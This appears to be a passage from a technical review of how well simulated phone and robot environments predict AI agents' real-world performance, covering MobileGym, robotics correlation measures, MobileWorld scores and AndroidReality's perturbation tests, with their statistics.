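Tasks in the same app can also fail together. One broken calendar app could make ten calendar tasks fail on the phone, and McNemar's test would count these as ten independent pieces of evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends calculating the error by group when questions are related, and Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the method to more than two models. The same statistical model should work for three environments if each task runs in at least two of them.

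A paired comparison can include only tasks that run in both environments. The bootloader and partition tasks in the Android security study would have no emulator results, so the comparison would not measure the sim-to-real gap on those tasks, even if results matched perfectly on the others.

### MobileGym's phone study

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, May 2026) compared a phone agent's results in a simulator and on a physical phone. The simulator, also called MobileGym, runs in a web browser and imitates 28 apps, including WeChat, Alipay and Reddit, without running Android or the original apps. The simulated apps are not connected to the companies' servers, so fraud checks and sudden delays occur only if someone adds them. But the test software can read and reset everything in the simulated phone, including account balances and sent messages.

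The researchers wanted to know whether an agent trained in the MobileGym simulator would also improve on a real phone. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 160 tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the ones that score well. Its success rate on 256 separate test tasks in the simulator rose from 9.4% to 22.2%.

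The phone tests used a Redmi Note 12 Turbo. Running all 256 tasks on one phone would have been slow, and the phone would have needed restoring by hand between tasks, so the researchers sorted the tasks by how often the model had passed them in four simulator runs before training and four after.

| Group | Passes before training | Passes after training | Tasks | Run on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
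| Uplift | 0–1 of 4 | 3–4 of 4 | 26 | 23 |
| Stable pass | 3–4 of 4 | 3–4 of 4 | 21 | 18 |
| Mid | any other combination | any other combination | 20 | 18 |
| Regression | 3–4 of 4 | 0–1 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable fail | 0–1 of 4 | 0–1 of 4 | 189 | 15 |

The main comparison uses the Uplift, Stable pass and Mid groups, which contain 67 tasks. Eight of them could not run safely or equivalently on the phone. Three would have changed an account permanently, one would have used up something nobody could restore, and four needed starting conditions, such as a history of past meetings, that the researchers could not recreate. That left 59 tasks, which the model attempted once before training and once after.

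| Group | Phone, before | Simulator, before | Phone, after | Simulator, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift (23 tasks) | 17.4% | 2.2% | 73.9% | 80.7% |
| Stable pass (18 tasks) | 61.1% | 95.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Mid (18 tasks) | 22.2% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| **All 59 tasks** | **32.2%** | **33.9%** | **72.9%** | **76.7%** |

### The 95.1% retained gain

The study's best-known figure is that the phone retained 95.1% of the gain from training. This is the improvement on the phone divided by the improvement in the simulator:

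$$\frac{72.9-32.2}{76.7-33.9}=\frac{40.7}{42.8}=95.1\%.$$

This figure measures how much of the training gain in the simulator carried over to the phone, not the success rate or the share of tasks with the same result in both environments. A model could retain all of its gain and still do far worse on the phone, for example by going from 40% to 80% in the simulator and from 10% to 50% on the phone. Separately, the scores in this study were close in the two environments, with gaps of 1.7 points before training and 3.8 after.

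The improvement on the phone is too large to be luck. The model passed 19 of the 59 tasks before training and 43 after. The results by group don't show how many tasks it passed before training and failed after, but there were at most nine. Even if there were nine, and so 33 newly passed tasks, McNemar's test gives a $p$ below 0.001.

Other details suggest that the model's behaviour carried over. On tasks that required changing something on the phone, the trained model's successful attempts took 12.2 steps on average, compared with 10.1 in the simulator. In one Reddit task, the real community required a tag on every post, but the simulator did not. The untrained model tapped the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. The trained model tapped it twice, then added the required tag and posted.

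Wu, Hao and colleagues call the experiment an existence proof that behaviour learned in MobileGym can carry over to a physical phone, and say it is not a comprehensive study of the gap between the two. The evidence supports that description well, but it gives much less support to the idea that a MobileGym score is within a few points of a phone score, especially for other models.

### A gap that disappears in the total

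Before training, the total scores in the simulator and on the phone differed by only the equivalent of one task in 59, because large differences within the totals cancelled out.

On the 18 Stable pass tasks, the untrained model scored 95.8% in the simulator but 61.1% on the phone, a loss of about six tasks. It did better on the phone in the Uplift and Mid groups, by about five tasks in total. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the simulator was accurate for this model, although the simulator score badly overstated performance on the tasks the model seemed to have mastered.

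Some of that drop probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A model that passes a task 70% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least three of four runs, so the Stable pass group will include a few tasks with simulator scores inflated by luck. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because even if the model's true success rate on these tasks were 85%, it would pass 11 or fewer of the 18 only about 1% of the time.

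After training, the model passed 17 of the 18 tasks on the phone, so the tasks were possible there. The sim-to-real gap can therefore depend heavily on the agent. A correction based on the untrained model would have been wrong for the trained one, even though both had the same simulator score on these tasks.

The tasks also differed slightly between the environments. To answer a question in the simulator, the agent had to open a special app and fill in a form, but on the phone it could reply in free text. On the 12 Uplift tasks that used this form in the simulator, the untrained model scored 2.1% there and 25.0% on the phone. Those three phone passes were most of the four it had in the whole Uplift group. If the phone had also required the form and the model had failed those three tasks as a result, the phone gain would have been 45.8 points and the retained gain 107%.

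The phone also had different contacts, places and app content from the simulator. The simulator stopped a run after ten identical actions, while a run on the phone could continue to the step limit. A stricter paired comparison would use the same answer format and stopping rule in both environments.

### How precise 59 phone runs are

With 59 single runs, chance alone makes each phone score uncertain by about 11 points either way. The usual approximation for a success rate $p$ over $n$ runs is

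$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or 11.3 points for the trained model's 72.9%. A Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 60% to 83%. If we treat the simulator score of 76.7% as exact, the trained model could be 16 points worse on the phone or 6 points better.

The retained gain is even less precise because it depends on two phone scores. In the most favourable case, where every changed result on the phone was an improvement, the gain of 40.7 points has a margin of about 12.5 points. The retained share would then lie between 66% and 124%, a range far too wide to justify the decimal in "95.1%". Any tasks that the model newly failed would widen this range further.

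A small phone trial can detect a large change, such as the effect of training here, but not a modest gap between environments. Suppose an agent attempts each task once in each environment and 15% of results change, as in Minitap's repeated rounds. If those changes are evenly split between gains and losses, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points with 59 tasks. A margin of 5 points would take about 230 tasks. In robotics, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* used more than 1,500 paired evaluations, but spread them over several control programs, two types of robot and eight families of tasks.

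More runs on the same phone would not show how much results vary between phones. Testing one small model before and after training also can't show whether a simulator ranks different models correctly.

### Choosing tasks by their simulator results

The 59 tasks leave out most of the benchmark's 256 test tasks. Of the 256, 189 were in the Stable fail group, where the model passed at most one of four simulator runs both before and after training. Leaving most of these out makes sense if the aim is to see whether a gain carries over, since they showed little or no gain. But the Stable fail group is also the most obvious place to look for tasks that fail in the simulator and pass on the phone, so cell $c$ of the two-by-two table is poorly covered.

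To check, the researchers drew 15 of the 189 tasks at random, replacing any that the phone could not reproduce. The model failed all 15 on the phone, both before and after training. This is reassuring but weak evidence. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of 15 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{15}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 18\%.$$

A success rate of up to about 18% is therefore still compatible with the result, and 18% of 189 tasks is 34 tasks.

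This matters for anyone who wants a phone score for the whole benchmark. If the trained model passed 72.9% of the 67 tasks in the main groups and none of the other 189, it would score 19% on the phone. With another 34 successes, it would score 32%. The simulator score of 22.2% is within this range, but the phone score could be nearly 1.5 times that, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the 72.9%.

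Sorting by simulator results probably also exaggerated the simulator gain. A task entered the Uplift group because the model did badly on it before training and well afterwards, and luck contributes to both. The simulator scores appear to come from the same runs that the researchers used for sorting, so the 42.8-point gain includes some of this luck. The phone runs were separate and did not share it, so the 95.1% figure may be slightly too low. Rerunning the simulator after sorting the tasks would remove the problem.

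An evaluator with too few phone runs for the whole suite could draw tasks at random from every group and weight the results by group size. This would give an estimate for the full suite, though with less precision on the tasks that changed most.

### Mistakes by the AI judge

MobileGym grades simulator runs by checking the data inside the simulated apps, but on the phone an AI model, Qwen3.6-Plus, judged runs from what appeared on the screen. The researchers reviewed all 118 phone runs by hand and found that Qwen3.6-Plus had misjudged 12 of them (10.2%). A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, also made 12 mistakes, some of them on different runs.

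The published phone scores use the corrected labels. Without the review, the judge's mistakes would have raised the untrained model's score from 32.2% to 37.3% and the trained model's from 72.9% to 74.6%. The gain would have fallen to 37.3 points and the retained share to 87%. The judge wrongly passed four runs from each version, but wrongly failed three of the trained model's runs and only one of the untrained model's.

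So eight points of the headline figure depended on people checking the judge. In any paired comparison, using different marking methods in the two environments can produce a gap even when the agent performs equally well in both. If checking every run by hand is impractical, the evaluator can at least use the screen-based judge in both environments and see how often it disagrees with the simulator's own data.

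### Earlier evidence from app crashes

The same question came up in app development before it came up for AI agents. Lin and colleagues ran a much larger paired comparison, using Douyin's test phones and their virtual counterparts. Between January and March 2022, they tested 103 versions of ten apps on both, at the same times and with matching app accounts. The virtual devices reproduced 92.4% of the phone failures, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. These rates are based on 390,286 failures on the phones and 415,137 on the virtual devices.

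Agreement looks much lower when counted by type of failure instead of by individual failure. The phones had 762 distinct types of failure, and only 374 of these (49%) also appeared on the virtual devices. The two measures can differ this much because the ten most frequent types made up 84.2% of all failures on the phones. A virtual device can therefore reproduce common bugs very well and still miss many rare ones.

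Defects in the drivers for common hardware, such as graphics chips, caused 27.6% of the discrepancies. These bugs did not appear on the virtual devices because those devices did not use the makers' drivers. The most frequent cause of a missed failure, accounting for 14.9% of them, was a bug in Android itself. It could crash an app when certain makers' services started on a phone that had been on for more than about 25 days. A benchmark that starts every task on a freshly reset phone would be unlikely to find this bug.

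Results also varied by phone maker. The virtual devices reproduced 96.4% of failures on Tecno phones but only 72.4% on Meizu phones, where a faulty video feature caused many crashes. Phones from six Chinese makers also shut down background apps so abruptly that some failures occurred up to 1,025 times as often on phones as on virtual devices. Lin and colleagues added this behaviour to the virtual devices and worked with makers to fix other faults. Afterwards, the virtual devices reproduced 94.7% of failures, and false positives fell to 0.9%.

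This is strong evidence that virtual devices are useful for finding bugs in ordinary apps. It does not establish that an AI agent would succeed equally often on virtual and physical devices, because an agent can fail without any crash, error or freeze. An app that refuses a login on an emulator, shows a CAPTCHA or hides the payment button is working as its developers intended, so a crash test records no failure even though the agent cannot finish its task.

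A crash test can also show a difference between a phone and its matching emulator when an agent's final results are the same on both. For example, an app may crash only on the phone, but an agent that reopens it may still complete the task.

Each step an agent takes also depends on what happened earlier in the run. Lin and colleagues' test program explored each app for up to six hours and had no goal to reach, so a slightly different screen mattered only if it led to a failure. For an agent, one unfamiliar screen can make all the later steps go wrong. If each step had a 1% chance of meeting a difference that ruined the run, a 27-step task like the café search on Alibaba's test phone would fail for that reason 24% of the time. The 1% is illustrative, and a capable agent would recover from many such differences. Measuring how often it recovers requires running the agent itself.

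## Whether simulator scores predict results on hardware

A paired comparison measures how far an agent's virtual score is from its physical one. Someone choosing between several agents only needs the agent that wins the virtual test to also win on hardware, which can happen even if every virtual score is wrong.

Roboticists have studied the question most. A 2024 study, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, compared several policies, the programs that control robots, on physical robots and in simulators. In one task, a robot had to pick up an empty drink can. One simulated version varied the lighting, background and table and averaged the results. Another matched the scene to photographs of the real one. Five policies have scores for the physical task and both simulated versions.

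| Policy | Physical robot | Simulator, varied scenes | Simulator, matched to photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 44.1% | 71.0% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 41.0% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 38.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.7% |

With varied scenes, every simulated score was half the physical one or less. The order was still right except for the bottom two.

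### Three measures of agreement

Suppose that $N$ systems each have a simulator score $x_i$ and a hardware score $y_i$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between simulator scores and hardware results is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, around 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they all lie on a falling line. It is about 0.97 for the simulator with varied scenes.

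The Spearman rank correlation uses only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s rank in the simulator and its rank on hardware, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Two policies are out of place by one rank each, so $\rho = 1-12/120 = 0.90$.

The 2024 study introduced a further measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each system, it takes the largest hardware score difference between that system and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all systems:

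$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator and the hardware disagree about the order of the pair, and 0 otherwise. In the varied scenes, the simulator misorders only the bottom two policies, whose physical scores differ by 16.0 points. The MMRV, for which lower is better, is therefore $(16.0+16.0)/5=6.4$ points, which is usually written as 0.064.

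The two simulators in the table show why one measure is not enough. Matching the scene to photographs cut the average error from 33 points to 13, but Pearson stayed at about 0.97 because it is unaffected by a constant shift or scaling of the scores. Spearman is 0.90 for both simulators because each swaps one pair of adjacent policies. Of the ranking measures, only the MMRV differs between them. The matched simulator's MMRV is 2.7 because it swapped two policies that were 6.7 points apart on the robot.

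Pearson also depends on how much the systems differ in performance. If they all perform about equally well on hardware, small chance differences can change the Pearson correlation a lot. They can also reorder the systems and lower Spearman, but they barely affect the MMRV.

None of the three helps someone who needs to know the success rate itself. A company may want to sell a robot only if it succeeds nine times in ten, and a regulator may want to know whether a dangerous ability has passed some threshold. A simulator that halves every score would mislead both, even if it ranks systems correctly.

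One remedy is to fit a line to systems that have both simulator and physical scores, then use it to predict physical scores ($y$) from new simulator scores ($x$). For the varied scenes, the best-fitting line is $y = 16.6 + 1.65x$. Despite the correlation of 0.97, it misses the physical scores of the two weakest policies by about 10 points each, though it comes within 4 points for the three best. It could do worse on a policy not used to fit it.

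### Tuning a simulator to predict a robot

Researchers can also adjust the simulator. Kadian, Truong and colleagues did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), using nine AI models that steered a small wheeled robot around cardboard obstacles. They scanned the room in 3D and did 810 runs, following the same routes in the real room and its virtual copy. The physical half took 40.5 hours.

The first tests used simulator settings much like those of a public competition held in 2019. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely, and the Pearson correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.60 for a score that also rewards short routes, but the simulator still put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in a different order from the robot tests.

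Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. When the virtual robot hit a wall, it slid along it, while the real robot stopped. The models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. A model could therefore score higher in the simulator just by getting better at sliding, which the real robot could not do.

Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error. It raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.84, and for the route score from 0.60 to 0.88. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five, and the average error in the route scores fell from 14 points to about 5.

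These figures probably overstate the tuned simulator's accuracy somewhat, because Kadian and colleagues used the same nine models in the same room to choose the settings and to test them. Setting random error to zero is suspicious, since real wheels never move perfectly, and they suspect that their model of the error was inaccurate. Turning off sliding is easier to trust, because there was a physical reason for it apart from the correlation. A fair check would test the tuned settings with new models in a new room.

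The test procedure, as well as the physics, can affect how well simulator scores predict results on hardware. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) got better predictions by training simulated and real policies on the same number of examples and choosing the final version of each in the same way.

### A simulator that worked less well for newer policies

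The 2024 study released its simulated scenes as a test suite called SIMPLER. For six policies on three groups of tasks, scores from the version of the scenes matched to photographs had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 with hardware results and an MMRV of 5.6 points. A method without a simulator, which compares a policy's choices with recorded human demonstrations, had a correlation of 0.31.

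Later results were less encouraging. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER sometimes matched physical results well, but that one newer policy did very badly at moving a simulated aubergine even though it often succeeded with a real one. Some policies cope better than others with slightly wrong colours or shadows, so the simulator's error depends on the policy.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two other simulators, using five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks, in 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones. The researchers also varied conditions such as the lighting, the position of the objects and the wording of the instructions, and measured how closely the simulated and physical results agreed for each kind of change.

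| Simulator | Average Pearson | Average Spearman | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 12.8 points |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 6.0 points |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 3.0 points |

SIMPLER's correlation was less than half of what it had been in 2024. The robot, tasks and policies had all changed, so this was not a clean repeat. Still, the drop shows that a published correlation applies to the policies and tasks it was measured on, and an evaluator cannot assume it holds for a new model.

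The averages also combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the instructions changed, but when the appearance of the scene changed, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of zero with the physical ranking.

With only five policies, a random order would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, so chance can produce results like these. The physical ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only about 45 physical runs for each kind of change. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from noise in the robot tests, which would make the simulators look worse than they are.

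### High correlations from new simulators

Developers of new simulators report much closer agreement. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a short video of a real scene into a simulated copy. For each of six scenes, they ran every policy 20 times in the real scene and 50 times in the copy.

Others compare their results with RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on physical robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) uses 752 RoboArena trials in which a robot had to pick something up. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the robot's surroundings with an AI model that generates what its cameras would see, and can repeat the benchmark for eight policies in 100 hours on one advanced chip. *WorldComposer* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) compare their simulated scenes with physical tests on smaller sets of policies.

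| Simulator | What each correlation compares | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Policies within each of six scenes | 0.90 on average, 0.81 at worst |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Policies on picking tasks | 0.96 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies over a whole benchmark | 0.99 |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies on three tasks, pooled | 0.91 |
| *X2Real* | One policy across different tasks | 0.96 on general tasks, 0.74 on all |

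A correlation across policies shows how well the simulator's scores distinguish good policies from bad ones. X2Real's correlation instead shows how well they distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, which is useful for finding a robot's weaknesses but not for choosing between robots.

A correlation pooled across policies and tasks can be high even when the simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order. Suppose that policy A scores 90% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one in the simulator, while policy B scores 80% and 10%. On the robot, A scores 80% and 10%, and B scores 90% and 20%. The Pearson correlation over the four pairs is 0.96, but the simulator ranks the wrong policy first on both tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 such pairs of methods and tasks, but it calculates the MMRV for each task separately before averaging. In this example, that would give an MMRV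 of 10 points, which would show that the ranking is wrong.

A policy can have similar success rates in simulation and on hardware but behave differently in each. In one of X2Real's tasks, putting a spoon into a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of physical runs and 80% of simulated ones, but it completed the task in different ways.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports one of the larger physical checks, with more than 1,600 trials of eight policies. Its simulator is also an AI video model. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates, as the can-picking simulator did. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt one policy most, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86. Each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, so the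 result may not extend to longer tasks.

Several of these simulators reached such agreement only after the policies received extra training. Jain and colleagues briefly trained the policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes before the simulated tests. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. *A Practical Recipe* found a similar benefit in REALM. A little extra training raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, but too much made the policies react unrealistically to changes in the scene. An outside evaluator who can use a commercial model only through its maker's servers usually cannot retrain it this way.

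The people who built the simulators produced all the correlations in the table. They chose the tasks, and they could keep improving the simulator until its results matched those on hardware. *A Practical Recipe* compared existing simulators instead of introducing one, and its averages were lower, though it also used harder conditions. The difference is a good reason to ask for a test on policies and scenes the developers had not seen when they built the simulator.

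### When a test is too easy to rank anyone

A simulator cannot rank systems that all get nearly the same score. Jain and colleagues ran each of their policies 4,500 times on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to very good. More runs would have made the LIBERO scores more precise, but no more useful for predicting performance on real robots.

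AndroidWorld may now have the same problem. Minitap's final agent averaged 98.0% on it, so another agent could beat that by two points at most. The two agents could still perform very differently on a customer's phone, where tasks are longer and apps less tidy.

### Six models on virtual and physical phones

The measures used in robotics can also be applied to phones, but the robotics figures cannot, because virtual and physical phones differ in logins, adverts and missing features rather than in shadows or friction. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives scores for six general-purpose models on MobileWorld, which uses virtual phones, and on MobileWorld-Real, which uses physical ones.

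| Model | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% | +15.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% | +15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% | +17.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 72.7% | +10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% | +28.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 62.6% | +7.0 |

The Pearson correlation is about 0.71. The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 12 and Spearman's $\rho = 1-72/210 = 0.66$. The MMRV is the average of each row's largest wrongly ordered difference. In table order, these are 0, 0.8, 1.5, 13.5, 13.5 and 0 points, which average 4.9.

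The models rank in the same order on MobileWorld and on physical phones, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rises from fifth place on MobileWorld to second on phones. An evaluator who used MobileWorld to choose a single model would have chosen Seed 2.1 Pro, which also came first on phones. But using it to drop the two weakest models before an expensive phone trial would have eliminated Gemini.

Every model in the table scored higher on the physical phones, but the gains ranged from 7 to 28 points, so no fixed correction would convert one score into the other. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model specialised in operating screens that is not in the table, scored lower on the physical phones, falling from 43.9% to 32.4%.

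Six models are too few to say how well MobileWorld predicts phone results. Without Gemini, the Pearson correlation would be 0.99 and the order perfect. Without Kimi K2.6, it would be 0.43. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of a correlation is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right).$$

With $r=0.71$ and $N=6$, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.24 to 0.97, which includes both no relationship and a nearly perfect one. The interval is only a rough guide, since the six models are not a random sample from a larger group.

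Chance also affects the individual scores. The MobileWorld scores cover 117 tasks, and Gemini passed about five fewer than Qwen 3.7 Plus. If Gemini had passed six more, it would have overtaken Qwen, and the MMRV would have fallen from 4.9 points to 0.6.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. The report has both scores for GUI-Owl and for UI-Venus-1.5-30B, which went from 17.1% to 33.0%. Adding these two much weaker models raises the Pearson correlation to 0.88 and the Spearman correlation to 0.83, because MobileWorld separates strong models from weak ones, which is easier than ordering the leading models. Adding them doesn't improve how MobileWorld orders the leading models, and Gemini is still in the wrong place.

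A larger problem is that the two benchmarks have different tasks, as AndroidWorld and RealMobile did in the comparison for Xiaomi's agent. Gemini may have risen because it handles live apps well, because it is good at MobileWorld-Real's tasks, or because of how the AI judges score it. Alibaba's policy is to use published scores where the test conditions are comparable and to run the other tests itself, so the scores may not all come from one setup.

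AndroidDaily offers a partial check, because its tasks differ from MobileWorld-Real's but Alibaba ran them on physical phones too. The same six models' scores on the two benchmarks have a Pearson correlation of more than 0.99, and Gemini again comes second. Changing the tasks therefore does not necessarily change the ranking, and Gemini's high place on MobileWorld-Real is unlikely to be luck. But the two phone tests also share the phone pool, the live apps and the judging system, any of which could explain why they agree with each other more than with MobileWorld.

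Separating these explanations would require running the same tasks on both kinds of phone, as in a paired comparison, but with many more agents. By the formula above, even with an observed correlation of 0.9, it would take about 14 agents for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.7.

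## Changing one feature of the environment at a time

Running the same tasks on a virtual and a physical phone shows how much an agent's success rate differs between them but not why, because the two phones differ in many ways at once. Evaluators can look for causes on a single virtual phone by changing one feature and keeping everything else the same, including the tasks and the success check. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with a light screen theme and 45 of the same 100 with a dark one, the dark theme lowered its success rate by 15 percentage points, give or take random variation. This conclusion holds only if the tasks are still possible after the change.

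### Twenty-four disturbances on a virtual phone

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. A program placed between the agent and the emulator can change how the screen looks, interfere with the agent's taps, or show something unexpected. The goals and success checks stay the same.

| What changes | Kinds | Examples | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
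| What the agent sees | 8 | Larger text, dark theme, landscape view | 44 |
| What its action does | 6 | A delayed or lost tap, a frozen app | 28 |
| What happens next | 10 | An advert, a permission request, a message notification | 44 |

Each task has one disturbance, which is the same for every agent. The drop in success for a category $c$ is

$$\Delta_c=\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{SR}_{c},$$

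where $\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}$ is the success rate without the disturbances and $\mathrm{SR}_{c}$ is the rate with them. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model, earned 27 points on the 44 interruption tasks when nothing interrupted it (61.4%), and 15.5 points with the interruptions (35.2%). Its drop was therefore 26.1 percentage points. The half point is possible because AndroidWorld gives partial credit on some tasks.

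| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance | 56.8% | 43.2% | 13.6 |
| Altered actions | 50.0% | 30.4% | 19.6 |
| Interruptions | 61.4% | 35.2% | 26.1 |
| All 116 tasks | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 |

The agent attempted each disturbed task only once, so chance also affects these figures. If 15% of results would have changed without any disturbance, as in Minitap's repeated rounds, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for all 116 tasks, 11 for a group of 44 and 14 for the group of 28. The disturbances clearly lowered this agent's performance, but the order of the three categories is much less certain.

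### Results for eight open agents

Liu and colleagues tested eight open models that specialise in operating screens and reported overall drops of 13 to 36 points. The upper end of that range is doubtful because it comes from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose undisturbed score they took from the model's own paper instead of measuring it. That score may reflect different conditions, since Liu and colleagues allowed 20 times as many steps as a person needs, while AndroidWorld typically allows twice what a person needs. They also didn't measure the undisturbed score of the other UI-TARS model, whose figures imply a drop of only about 7 points, below the stated range.

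The six GUI-Owl models ran under both conditions and give a cleaner comparison.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Drop in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 | 24% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 | 35% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 | 46% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 | 31% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 | 35% |
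| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 | 36% |

According to Liu and colleagues, changed appearance caused the largest and most uniform losses, delayed or lost actions caused the smallest for most agents, and the effect of interruptions varied most between agents. They attribute the difference to how agents recover. When a tap has no effect, an agent usually taps again, which is the right response to a lost tap. But if a new layout has moved the button, tapping the same spot again won't help, yet some agents did so dozens of times.

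The explanation is plausible, but the scores only weakly support the ranking. For at least four of the eight agents, including GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, altered actions did not cause the smallest drop. The categories also contain different tasks, so an agent may have more successes to lose in one category than in another.

The ranking also depends on how severe the researchers made each disturbance. In the lost-tap condition, each action had an 8% chance of disappearing, so a ten-step task would lose at least one action 57% of the time. A higher rate would probably have reduced performance more, and a smaller change in text size would probably have reduced it less.

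A similar test of web agents, *StressWeb* (2026), produced a different order. Changes to what the agents perceived lowered the average success rate by 4.5 to 8.5 points, and pop-ups lowered it by 11.3. Changing the rules of interaction so that controls no longer followed common conventions lowered it the most, by 28.1 points.

### Causes and possible artefacts

Liu and colleagues also read the records of failed runs, which show how a small disturbance can make an agent fail a task. In one run, the agent had to set the screen to maximum brightness. It correctly dismissed a message notification, but then ended up on the home screen and declared the task complete. In another, the agent had to delete three recipes. It accepted a fake security prompt, worked through several pages of checks and ran out of steps before reaching the recipe app.

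Message notifications reduced the six GUI-Owl models' average success from 73% to 13%, but these percentages come from only five tasks. The 24 kinds of disturbance are spread over 116 tasks, so each kind has fewer than five on average. A result for one kind can suggest a major weakness and justify more tests, but it is too little evidence to estimate the disturbance's effect.

Another large drop, from 59% to 13% on eight tasks, followed a switch to a more compact display. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to agents that keep using old button positions. But the failures could look the same if the software that turns an agent's coordinates into taps still assumed the old screen size, because even a well-aimed tap would miss. Liu and colleagues do not report whether people could complete the disturbed tasks through the same software, which would have helped rule this out.

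Knowing how an agent fails can suggest a remedy. Liu and colleagues added a step to GUI-Owl-7B that checked, before each action, for repeated failures, actions without effect, pop-ups and signs that the agent had lost track of its goal. The number of failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The improvement without disturbances suggests that the disturbances had exposed general weaknesses, although some of the improvement could be chance.

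### Why a weak agent can show a small drop

A small drop in score under disturbances is weak evidence of robustness if the agent scored poorly without them. An agent that fails every task without disturbances will have a drop of zero. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B earned 14 points on the 44 interruption tasks without interruptions and 13 with them, a drop of 2.3 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its low starting score.

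Dividing the drop by the undisturbed score makes agents of different strength easier to compare. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B lost the most percentage points of the six GUI-Owl models, but GUI-Owl-1.5-2B lost a larger share of its undisturbed score, 46% compared with 36%. The 32B model still completed far more tasks under disturbance than the 2B model, so the disturbed scores also matter when choosing between them.

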